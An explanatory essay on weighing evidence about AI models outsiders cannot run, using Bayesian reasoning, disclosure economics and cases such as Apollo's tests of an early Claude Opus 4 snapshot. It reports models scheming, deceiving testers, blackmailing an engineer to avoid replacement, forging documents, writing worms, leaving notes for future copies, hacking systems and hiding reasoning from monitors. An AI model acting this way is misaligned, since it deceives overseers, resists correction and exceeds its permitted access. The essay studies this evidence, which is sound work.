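# How Much Weight to Give Findings on AI Models That Outsiders Cannot Access

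## What these findings are and why outsiders cannot repeat them

In May 2025 Anthropic released a language model called Claude Opus 4, along with a system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model's tests and safeguards. The card included findings from an outside group, Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model. Apollo reported that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) the group had studied. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) soon reported the finding to a general audience. But Anthropic never released the version Apollo tested, so readers cannot run it to check the finding.

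Much of the best-known evidence about misbehaving AI systems comes from a company, or a group working by agreement with it, that observes something alarming in a model the public will never use and publishes a description. The description may be accurate in every detail, but a reader who doubts Apollo's result, for example, cannot repeat the test the way a chemist can buy the reagents and repeat a published reaction. How far to believe such a result therefore depends on who did the testing and on what checking is still possible without the model.

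### Who does the testing

Developers publish many of these findings themselves, mainly in system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared how the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro described tests of chemical and biological misuse. Each contained some useful details that the other two lacked, so what readers learn about a test depends partly on which company ran it.

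A risk report is a developer's published argument about how dangerous its current models are. Anthropic (2025) tried the format in a pilot and now publishes such reports regularly. They often contain redactions, which are removals of information at the developer's request. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company cut some text because it might help people misuse AI, and some because it would reveal commercial secrets for too little public benefit. Footnotes mark several of these redactions, including in the passages on experience with earlier models and on the screening of training environments. Both passages form part of the argument that the model has no dangerous goals of its own.

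Apollo is a contracted evaluator, an outside group that tests a model by agreement with its developer, paid or unpaid. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, is another. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors and that some decline. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Evaluators who work with OpenAI sign confidentiality agreements, and the sample terms the company has published cover unreleased models, their saved versions and anything those models write. An evaluator who sees a model deceive someone therefore cannot freely share the transcript with outsiders.

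Governments also test AI models, chiefly through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave these institutes access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. The testers found ways past the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

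Almost all of this happens with the developer's cooperation. METR lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026 and marks 12 of them as partnerships. The other three concern Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. METR's level of access is unusual. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that most third-party assessment relies on public information and public products, and calls such assessment valuable but insufficient. It points out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld an unwelcome result.

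### How a model ends up out of reach

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and later training can change the model's behaviour a great deal. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 gives some examples. When testers asked an early version for a Facebook comment persuading someone to join Al-Qaeda, it offered three, but the launch version refused. The public only ever had access to the launch version, so readers could not check the early version's response by trying the same request.

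An internal-only model never leaves the company that built it. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that act through software tools with little human direction) spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Charnock and colleagues use a broader term, "internally deployed", which they define by the work a model does, such as AI research or generating training data. Their term also covers models that customers can use, which are easier for outsiders to study than internal-only ones.

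Some models are released only to chosen partners. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, largely because the model is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software. The model's *System Card* (2026) was Anthropic's first for a model it had not made generally available. The partners may use the model only for cybersecurity, so even they would presumably need permission to study whether it deceives people.

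Developers also make variants purely for testing. A "helpful-only" model answers any request, including harmful ones, and testers use it to learn what a model could do if somebody defeated its safeguards. Few outsiders would ask for these variants to be public, but companies publish findings about them. While checking whether Opus 4 might deliberately underperform on dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic examined the helpful-only variant's reasoning on a task that asked for detailed instructions for synthesising influenza. In around 2% of transcripts, the reasoning included plans to give a less detailed answer because the request was harmful.

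That figure came from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. Companies often hide the unedited version from users or replace it with a summary, so even with a public model, a customer can see what the model did but not the reasoning behind it. For some claims, that reasoning is most of the evidence. OpenAI gave several evaluators of GPT-5 direct access to the model's unedited reasoning on the grounds that scheming, or deliberate underperformance, might be visible nowhere else.

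### Three kinds of checking

Whether anyone can check a finding depends on what the check is supposed to establish.

A sceptical reader may want to confirm that the testers ran the scenario they describe and that the model did what they say it did. This requires the logs, and preferably help from the people who kept them, but not running the model again. After the Hugging Face attack, three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises doing this kind of work, published as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mistakes in such reports can be innocent. The day after it published the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. An outsider could hardly have caught that mistake without the transcripts.

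Repeating a test means running the same scenario on the same model. A language model's answers vary between runs, so testers usually report results as rates. In one scenario, Opus 4 had access to fictional emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic found that it attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when, according to the emails, the replacement shared its values. Outsiders could check whether a rate like this was a fluke or a miscount by repeating the test, but they would need the model snapshot, the exact prompts and any software the testers wrapped around the model.

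Repeating a test would also repeat the faults in its design. Anthropic built the blackmail scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. An exact repetition would produce the same high rate of blackmail without showing how the model acts when it has other options. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, causes a similar problem. In one transcript, Opus 4 remarked that the conversation rested on a fictional premise. If that recognition changes a model's behaviour, it will probably do so again when the test is repeated.

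The reader may also look for the same behaviour in another model. This is the only one of the three that an outsider can attempt without permission, since any public model will do. The results bear on whether a behaviour is a quirk of one training run or something that models of this type tend to do. Anthropic's earlier models, for example, also chose blackmail in a noticeable fraction of runs. But tests on other models cannot confirm the original report. Apollo claimed that the early snapshot of Opus 4 deceived more than the other models it was compared with. Tests on those models could show that they deceive, and even how often, but not whether the snapshot deceived more. Failing to find the behaviour elsewhere would not refute the claim either, because the snapshot may really have been worse.

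A verification route is any arrangement that lets someone other than the developer check a claim about a model the public cannot use. A route that works for one kind of checking may be useless for another. For example, a reviewer who spends six days with the logs can confirm a report but cannot do new runs. Access to the finished model would let the reviewer do many new runs, but that model may not be the version the claim is about.

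### From GPT-4 to internal models

Outsiders have tested unreleased versions of models at least since GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023. OpenAI gave several early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. Barnes's *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations* describes ARC as a third-party evaluator for OpenAI and Anthropic, concerned with whether a model could gain resources on its own and evade human oversight. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on the tasks being tested), and it never had the version that OpenAI launched, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. In preliminary tests, the model was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

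People remember a smaller episode, in which GPT-4 needed a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. When the testers prompted it to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. OpenAI described the exchange in four bullet points.

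For the next two years, outsiders still did most such work shortly before a model's release, and a summary of their results appeared in the system card. Their access improved. ARC had several early versions of GPT-4; for GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI gave outside groups early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the raw reasoning. Anthropic described its assessment of Opus 4, for which it brought in Apollo, as a first pilot.

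In 2026 attention shifted from upcoming releases to the models companies were already using internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for a pilot whose results appeared in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR lists a second risk assessment exercise from August to October. Outsiders also began to review the developers' own arguments. METR (2026) examined one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with access to some non-public material. In that section, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's original review found that the report did not adequately support this claim.

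### Why the gap matters more now

When companies released their best models fairly soon after building them, anyone could roughly check a finding about an internal model by testing a related model once it was public. This check is less informative the further internal models are ahead of public ones.

Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview probably has no dangerous goals partly by citing its continuity with earlier models, which had shown no warning signs after release. The company gave this argument less weight than it had before because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between previous releases. Outsiders who reason from public models to internal ones should be similarly cautious, and they lack the internal monitoring data that Anthropic could use instead.

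By late 2026 the gap between unreleased and public models appears to be large. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some also said that the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write cover stories for the people monitoring them. These claims are anonymous, and outsiders cannot run the models to test them. The claims about capability have better support. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, but nobody can check a claim about deception that way.

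The same sources told Mills of a debate over whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. Readers would then lose the later public version as well. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic's own staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company published the system card, and the company came to use it heavily for coding and generating data. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the policy think tank IAPS, argues that detailed risk reports may be one of the few ways to catch dangers from such use before they materialise. Hugging Face had no such warning about the model that did most to break into its systems, which OpenAI had never planned to let outsiders use.

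## How far a report that cannot be repeated should change a reader's mind

A reader who cannot run a model can only rely on other people's reports of what it did. Philosophers call such evidence testimony. Most of what anyone believes rests on testimony, so having to trust a report is no reason to dismiss it.

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson can rationally believe a claim by having good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it, even if the layperson could never understand the expert's reasons. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. His examples include a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. He added that scientists repeat each other's experiments only when the result is important and something about it seems fishy.

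Hardwig accepted that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He thought these suspicions matter less among peers, who can test a biased colleague's arguments. Outside experts mostly lack that safeguard when a model stays inside a company. A university specialist can judge whether Apollo's scenarios were sensible but cannot check what the snapshot did in them, and on that point is a layperson too. Questions about motive therefore matter more for such a model than in physics.

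Hardwig also held that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the claim itself. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this part of the argument and keeps the rest. Almassi's position fits better with probability theory. If people are more likely to make a report when a claim is true than when it is false, hearing the report should raise a reader's confidence in the claim.

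### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an evaluator runs one test for deception on a snapshot and will publish the result either way. Let *d* be the chance that the test detects deception if it is present, and *f* the chance of a false alarm if it is absent. The likelihood ratio of a positive report is *d*/*f*. With the illustrative values *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, the ratio is 8. A reader who gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand would now give it odds of 8 to 9, or about 47%.

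False alarms matter more than missed detections here. A test that never missed the behaviour would raise the ratio only from 8 to 10, but halving the false alarms would raise it to 16. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann reflect this in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), where they define a source's reliability as 1 − *f*/*d* (their own symbols differ). This is 0 for a source that answers at random and 1 for any source that never raises a false alarm, however often it misses the truth.

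The value of *f* depends on what the reader takes the report to show. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one scenario. If the claim is only that the model did this in that scenario, a false report would require a serious mistake or dishonesty, so *f* is small. If the claim is that the model would blackmail people in ordinary use, *f* is much larger, because the scenario left the model so few options. The report can therefore be much stronger evidence for the narrow claim than for the broad one.

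### Selective reporting

Now suppose the evaluator runs ten independent tests for the behaviour and announces a finding if any is positive, without mentioning the other tests. If the behaviour is real, at least one positive is almost certain. If it is not, each test still has a 10% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 8 for a single test to about 1.5.

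Publishing the number of tests would solve this problem. If only one test in ten were positive, that would be strong evidence against the claim, since a real behaviour would have produced about eight positives. Five positives out of ten would support the claim, with a likelihood ratio of about 18. The number of attempts still matters even though real tests are rarely independent and seldom all target one behaviour. A rate such as 84% is more informative than a single alarming transcript, but readers would also want to know how many other scenarios the testers tried first.

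Selection also affects how much a reader should infer when no report appears. Suppose the reader knows that one test took place and that the evaluator publishes every positive result and no negative ones. The likelihood ratio for no report is then (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), or 0.22, which is good evidence that the behaviour is absent. If the evaluator publishes only 30% of positive results, the ratio is (1 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.03), or 0.78, which is weak evidence.

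The 30% rule does not weaken the positive reports that do appear, because it reduces the chances of a true report and a false one by the same factor, which leaves their ratio at 8. The rule would weaken these reports only if false alarms were more likely than real findings to get through.

| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | From 1% | From 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, positive | 8 | 7.5% | 47% | 89% |
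| At least one positive in ten tests | 1.5 | 1.5% | 15% | 61% |
| Silence, if 30% of positives are published | 0.78 | 0.8% | 8% | 44% |
| Silence, if all positives are published | 0.22 | 0.2% | 2.4% | 18% |

When an outside review is not published, what readers can infer from its absence may depend on the evaluator's contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes possible arrangements ranging from disclosing nothing about a review to publishing detailed, continuing reports. If the parties agreed from the start to publish nothing, readers cannot infer anything about the findings from the lack of a report.

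### Reports that would have appeared anyway

Some reports would appear whether or not their claims were true, perhaps because someone made up the result or because a company wanted the publicity. If the chance of this is *e*, the probability of the report is at most 1 if the claim is true and at least *e* if it is false, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*e*. If *e* is 5%, even a perfect test gives a ratio of at most 20, and the illustrative test's ratio falls from 8 to 5.6. If *e* is 20%, the cap is 5 and the illustrative test's ratio falls to 3. A company can raise this cap only by giving readers reason to believe that it would not have published the finding if it were false, not by running more trials.

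*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) sets out and tests a model by Bovens and Hartmann that shows where such a number might come from. In the model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a "randomizer", which gives a positive report with some fixed probability whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a company is reliable and thinks an unreliable one would report the behaviour half the time. Then *e* is 10% × 0.5, or 5%, and the ratio is 19.

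In this model, the reader updates both their belief in the claim and their trust in the company. If the reader initially gave the claim a 10% chance, the report raises that to 68% and lowers trust in the company from 90% to 64%. If they gave it only a 1% chance, the report raises that to 16% and lowers trust from 90% to 15%. So a sufficiently surprising report should make readers doubt both the source and their own earlier view. Merdes and colleagues acknowledge that real sources do not typically answer at random, but they defend the model as a minimal picture of a source about which the reader knows very little.

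### When several reports agree

Two positive reports with a ratio of 8 each would multiply a reader's odds by 64, but only if they are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one report doesn't help us predict the other. Bovens and Hartmann illustrate this condition with a detective story. One witness says the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The accounts fit together, but this is unimpressive if the witnesses could have conferred, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest.

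Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert was more likely to agree when the first was right than when the first was wrong. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, they are as accurate as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. The news stories that repeated Apollo's finding on Opus 4 therefore gave readers no extra reason to believe it.

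Evaluators who share a test suite are somewhere between followers and independent witnesses. Suppose two groups run the same scenarios, each with the illustrative rates, and half of all false alarms come from a flaw in the scenarios that would mislead anyone who used them. Two positive reports then multiply the odds by about 12, rather than the 64 they would if the reports were independent. If the groups share a snapshot of the model instead, both may describe it correctly, but their agreement doesn't support a claim about the released model if the snapshot behaves differently.

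Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that repeated results from one instrument sometimes support a hypothesis more than results from several independent instruments do. An instrument that gives random results is unlikely to produce a run of positives, so a run suggests that the instrument works. Suppose a reader gives an instrument a 10% chance of being reliable and expects an unreliable one to give a positive result 20% of the time. Two positives from the same instrument multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 3.8, compared with 2.4 for one positive from each of two such instruments.

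Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating unreliable sources as random and modelled them as systematically biased. A biased instrument gives the same wrong answer every time, so a second positive result from it adds nothing, and varied evidence regains its advantage. This model seems closer to AI testing, where a leading prompt or a faulty grader will probably mislead testers in much the same way on every run.

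Readers can sometimes tell whether a second opinion is independent. Goldman suggests asking whether the second expert considered objections that the first had missed, and whether the second could have disagreed. METR met this standard when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risk from automated research and found the support inadequate. Because METR does not automatically endorse what Anthropic writes, its agreement is stronger evidence.

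### What silence from an interested party means

The discussion so far has assumed that publication follows a fixed rule, but companies choose what to publish with their own interests in mind. Two economists worked out in 1981 how a rational audience should respond. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best to reveal the exact number.

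Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion by modelling a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. Buyers respond with what he called "extreme skepticism" and assume that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable. By this logic, if a system card doesn't mention deception, readers should assume the worst.

The argument depends on conditions that often fail for AI models. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, whereas readers of a system card often cannot tell whether the company ran a particular test. Suppose a company publishes reassuring results and hides alarming ones. If everyone knows it ran the illustrative test, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of the bad behaviour, the same as a published positive. The ratio falls to 1.6 if there is a 50% chance that it ran the test,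 and to 1.2 if the chance is 20%. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyers can in effect verify a salesman's statement that he has reported everything he knows, but he did not explore the more realistic case in which they cannot.

Grossman also assumed that buyers can check what a seller tells them at no cost, for example by weighing a diamond. He contrasted this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which patients cannot easily verify. A developer's statement that an internal model is well aligned is more like the doctor's claim.

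The theory also assumes that the seller loses nothing by disclosing, but AI developers have legitimate reasons to withhold details. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that publishing the exact prompts can help people misuse models and makes it harder to show that later models did not train on them. Liability also deters disclosure. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal safe harbours so that organisations would report risks early enough for others to act. Because an honest company and one with something to hide can both cite these reasons, readers learn less from a company's silence.

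Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and buyers should assume that the rest are no better than the worst fact he reported. Readers can reasonably make the same assumption about unreported results when a system card presents a handful of favourable ones. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have incentives to disclose selectively, and suggests third-party audits among the remedies.

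A developer's silence is therefore usually only mild evidence of bad news. It is stronger evidence when readers have a specific reason to think a test took place. If a company published results from a deception test for its last model but reports none for the next, without explanation, readers should be nearly as suspicious as Grossman's buyers.

### Admissions against interest

Companies themselves disclosed most of the findings that worry people, as Anthropic did with the blackmail results. It seems unlikely that a company would report something so unflattering unless it were true. This reasoning assumes that companies prefer good news, which has some support from medicine. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies.

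An unfavourable finding deserves extra trust if the company checks bad news more carefully before publishing it. Suppose these checks remove three quarters of the false alarms but also a tenth of the true ones. The illustrative ratio then rises from 8 to about 29. The fact that companies rarely publish unfavourable findings does not by itself make them more credible. If a company suppresses true and false alarms at the same rate, the ratio for those it publishes stays the same, as with the 30% rule.

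Sceptics reply that an alarming finding can also advertise a powerful product. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had an unreleased "Model 2", which was noticeably better at many internal tasks. That is useful information about risk, but investors also learn from it that the company has something better than its public products. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* gives another example. While warning that AI could soon improve itself beyond human oversight, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase.

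If there is a 10% chance that the company would have published the finding for publicity whether or not it was true, the ratio of 29 falls to about 6, lower than before the extra checking. That chance depends on the finding. A model that outwits its testers sounds impressive, but Anthropic's admission that it had attributed a quotation to the wrong model had no publicity value. Some admissions are also hardly voluntary, because a company has less freedom to stay silent or invent a story when other organisations own the affected systems. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

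Actions that cost money are more convincing than statements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. A company that wanted only publicity could have issued the warning and released the model on schedule. The cost may have been modest, though. By early September, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, OpenAI was promising a broad release soon, with the strongest cyber capabilities initially limited to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The delay is decent evidence that OpenAI took the risk seriously, but weaker evidence that Astra was dangerous, since in August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out critical capabilities. In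 September OpenAI went further and said that Astra had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, but this was only a statement, and it also advertised the model's power.

### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills's report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI is a harder case, because the people making the admissions are anonymous. According to these sources, rapid advances have made the models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that laypeople can use to choose between experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and their track records. Without knowing who the sources are, readers lack most of what they need to assess the last three. They have to trust that Mills judged the sources well, which adds another link to Hardwig's chain of reasons.

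The report is strong evidence that a good number of well-placed people are worried, because they know their own opinions and Mills would have to be badly mistaken or dishonest for the claim to be false. It is weaker evidence about how common the worry is. If the companies had a combined staff of 5,000, two dozen people would be about half a percent of it, and worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. As with the ten tests, but on a larger scale, a persistent reporter might find two dozen worried people in companies of this size even if the models were fairly well controlled.

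The number of sources also adds less support than it seems to. Colleagues who take part in the same internal debates could easily have talked to each other, and some may have inferred that a model is uncontrollable from one incident they all heard about. Earlier reports may draw on the same people. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted an unnamed source on the "real concern" among researchers. If that person also spoke to Mills, the two reports are not fully independent.

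Other evidence is more independent. In September, Fortune (2026) carried an on-the-record warning that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", from a speaker whose reputation was at stake. The August article in Axios also cited the UK AI Security Institute, which counted 19 occasions in cyber tests when the two companies' models did something unauthorised. In some of these, a model tried to set up false identities online or to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's count supports the claim that recent models sometimes exceed their limits in tests, but not the claim that newer internal models are worse.

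The sources have mixed motives. Employees who own shares could lose money if the warnings frightened investors, which makes the warnings more credible, but they could gain if investors focused on the claim that the unreleased models are far more powerful. Some sources want companies to stop training new models, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. In the replies that Mills quotes, the companies' spokespeople did not dispute the account. OpenAI's cited new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's mentioned a delay to training for security reasons. These replies are consistent with a real control problem, but a company that was merely being careful might have given them too.

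A reader might guess that such an article had a 90% chance of appearing if the strongest internal models often evade control in tests, and a 30% chance if they don't. The article would then be three times as likely if the claim is true, so someone who already thought the claim as likely as not, given the summer's escapes, would move to 75%. The article should add much less support to the stronger claim that containment is impossible, because sources who had seen only a series of difficult tests might well have used the same words, and Mills notes that some insiders think the problem is fixable.

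## Whether the version tested is the version people use

Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic wrote that the findings largely matched what its own staff had seen. Readers can hardly expect better confirmation when so few people have access to a model. But Anthropic kept training Opus 4 after Apollo's tests, so even an accurate report on the snapshot may be a poor guide to the model people use.

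### The early snapshot of Opus 4

Apollo's scenarios give a model a goal and some computer access in a fictional workplace, where it then learns that the company's plans conflict with that goal. In one scenario, the company is about to replace the model, and the model can access files that appear to hold its own weights and its successor's. Apollo counts how often the model schemes, meaning it covertly works against the people it answers to.

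The snapshot deceived more than any model Apollo had studied before. It was also more proactive about it, and sometimes kept up a deception when questioned. It forged legal documents, tried to write self-propagating worms and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably all have failed. It judged the snapshot incapable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming, and found it less capable than two older Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally, because it schemed so often when deception was useful.

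Anthropic attributed most of this to excessive obedience. Developers can give a model standing instructions in a "system prompt" before a conversation starts, and early versions of Opus 4 followed harmful ones far too readily. When Anthropic's testers told an early snapshot that it was a shopping assistant for the dark web, it searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Early snapshots also complied almost every time testers asked them to help an app sell sham medical products. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant.

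Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data, but it did not think the omission was the only cause, so it also changed its training in several other ways. It reported that the final model very rarely obeyed such prompts.

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It believed the model's behaviour was now "roughly in line with other deployed models", based partly on similar scenarios in its own automated audits. Anthropic called the original result, an increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning. The system card included Apollo's account of the problem, but readers had to rely on Anthropic's own assessment that the problem had gone.

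### Apollo's retest

After the release, Apollo Research ran its scenarios on the public version and published a comparison with its snapshot results in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. Apollo already had the snapshot results, and any customer could use the released model, so all it needed from Anthropic was permission to publish.

Apollo used seven tasks and two kinds of prompt. One pushed the model, telling it to make sure it achieved its goal in the long term and that nothing else mattered. The other only stated the goal, or in one task gave none. Apollo pooled the runs from all seven tasks. Without the push, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot, and their 95% intervals did not overlap. In four of the tasks, the released model did not measurably scheme without the push. With the push, the difference between the two versions was not statistically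 significant.

Pooling makes these results look more precise than they are. The intervals treat every run as separate evidence, but the runs come from only seven scenarios. The rate fell in five scenarios and rose in one without the push, and fell in four and rose in three with it, so an eighth scenario might have gone either way.

The pattern fits poorly with Anthropic's explanation. If obedience to system prompts caused most of the scheming, fixing it should have helped most where the system prompt was most forceful, but Apollo found no significant change there. Anthropic could reply that its fixes targeted harmful instructions. A model might learn not to buy fentanyl for its users but still ruthlessly pursue a goal that is harmless in itself, such as spreading renewable energy, one of Apollo's examples. Anthropic could settle the question by retraining the snapshot with only the missing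 dataset restored and running the tests again.

Anthropic was partly right to believe that the final model was in line with others. Even at the reduced rate, Opus 4 schemed more than every Claude Sonnet model Apollo compared it with. Its rate may have been closer to those of other companies' models, because Apollo noted that it had found the snapshot's rates exceptional before testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

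Apollo's original claim about ability also holds for the released model, which still schemed in some scenarios and, like the snapshot, regularly left notes for its successor. The claim that Opus 4 was unusually prone to scheming holds only in a weaker form. Apollo's published example of the most extreme behaviour comes from the snapshot. In that transcript, the model forged a legally binding corporate commitment to animal welfare and wrote a script to restore its files if anyone deleted them. The script would probably have failed even inside the simulation, because the model had misconfigured the scheduled task that was supposed to run it. Readers who had seen only the system card's phrase "self-propagating worms" might have expected something more capable.

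Apollo Research is still unsure whether its advice against deployment was right or too cautious. When it gave the advice, it did not know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or what safeguards Anthropic planned, and it found its scenarios hard to relate to real use. It now describes the advice as a soft recommendation to investigate and do more safety training before deployment, which is close to what Anthropic did. Apollo also drafted the wording it wishes it had used, in which it predicts that everyday users would probably experience some form of deception. This prediction goes further than the original advice, and the tests support it poorly because they did not measure how often ordinary work resembles a fictional company that is about to replace its AI.

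### The o1 system card

A snapshot can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. Soon after OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in December 2024, the analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that o1 was worse in many ways than the earlier o1-preview on OpenAI's own benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that OpenAI had run some of these tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions, instead of the release version. Roon said the real o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

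The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz first drafted a review of OpenAI's o1 system card on the assumption that it described o1. In the rewritten version, *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI tested a weaker model for dangerous abilities, labelled the results "o1" and released a stronger model. Mowshowitz sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December and asked which parts of the card applied to the released model and to o1 pro, a more powerful version. OpenAI had given no substantive answer two days later, so Mowshowitz had to guess section by section, presuming, for example, that METR had tested the final o1.

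Roon's defence was that rapid progress meant OpenAI had to write these cards more often, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous rather than to measure its abilities. But certifying that a model is not dangerous requires an upper limit on what the released version can do, and OpenAI described its results as a lower bound. Testing a weaker checkpoint lowers that bound further.

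A better defence of testing an earlier version is that if it falls far short of a danger threshold, a little more training is unlikely to make it reach the threshold. Testers may also learn more from three weeks with a nearly finished model than from three rushed days with the final one. This defence works when the margin is wide and the later changes are small. Readers can't judge either condition if they don't know that the versions differ, and Mowshowitz complained that the o1 card did not mention the difference.

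OpenAI was clearer the next time, covering the matter in about half a page of the o3-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025). The company stated that outside testers who attacked the model and participants in two persuasion studies had used a "near-final" checkpoint, and that it had run all other tests on the launched model. The two versions had the same base and differed by small improvements in the last stage of training, and OpenAI judged that its conclusions about risk still held.

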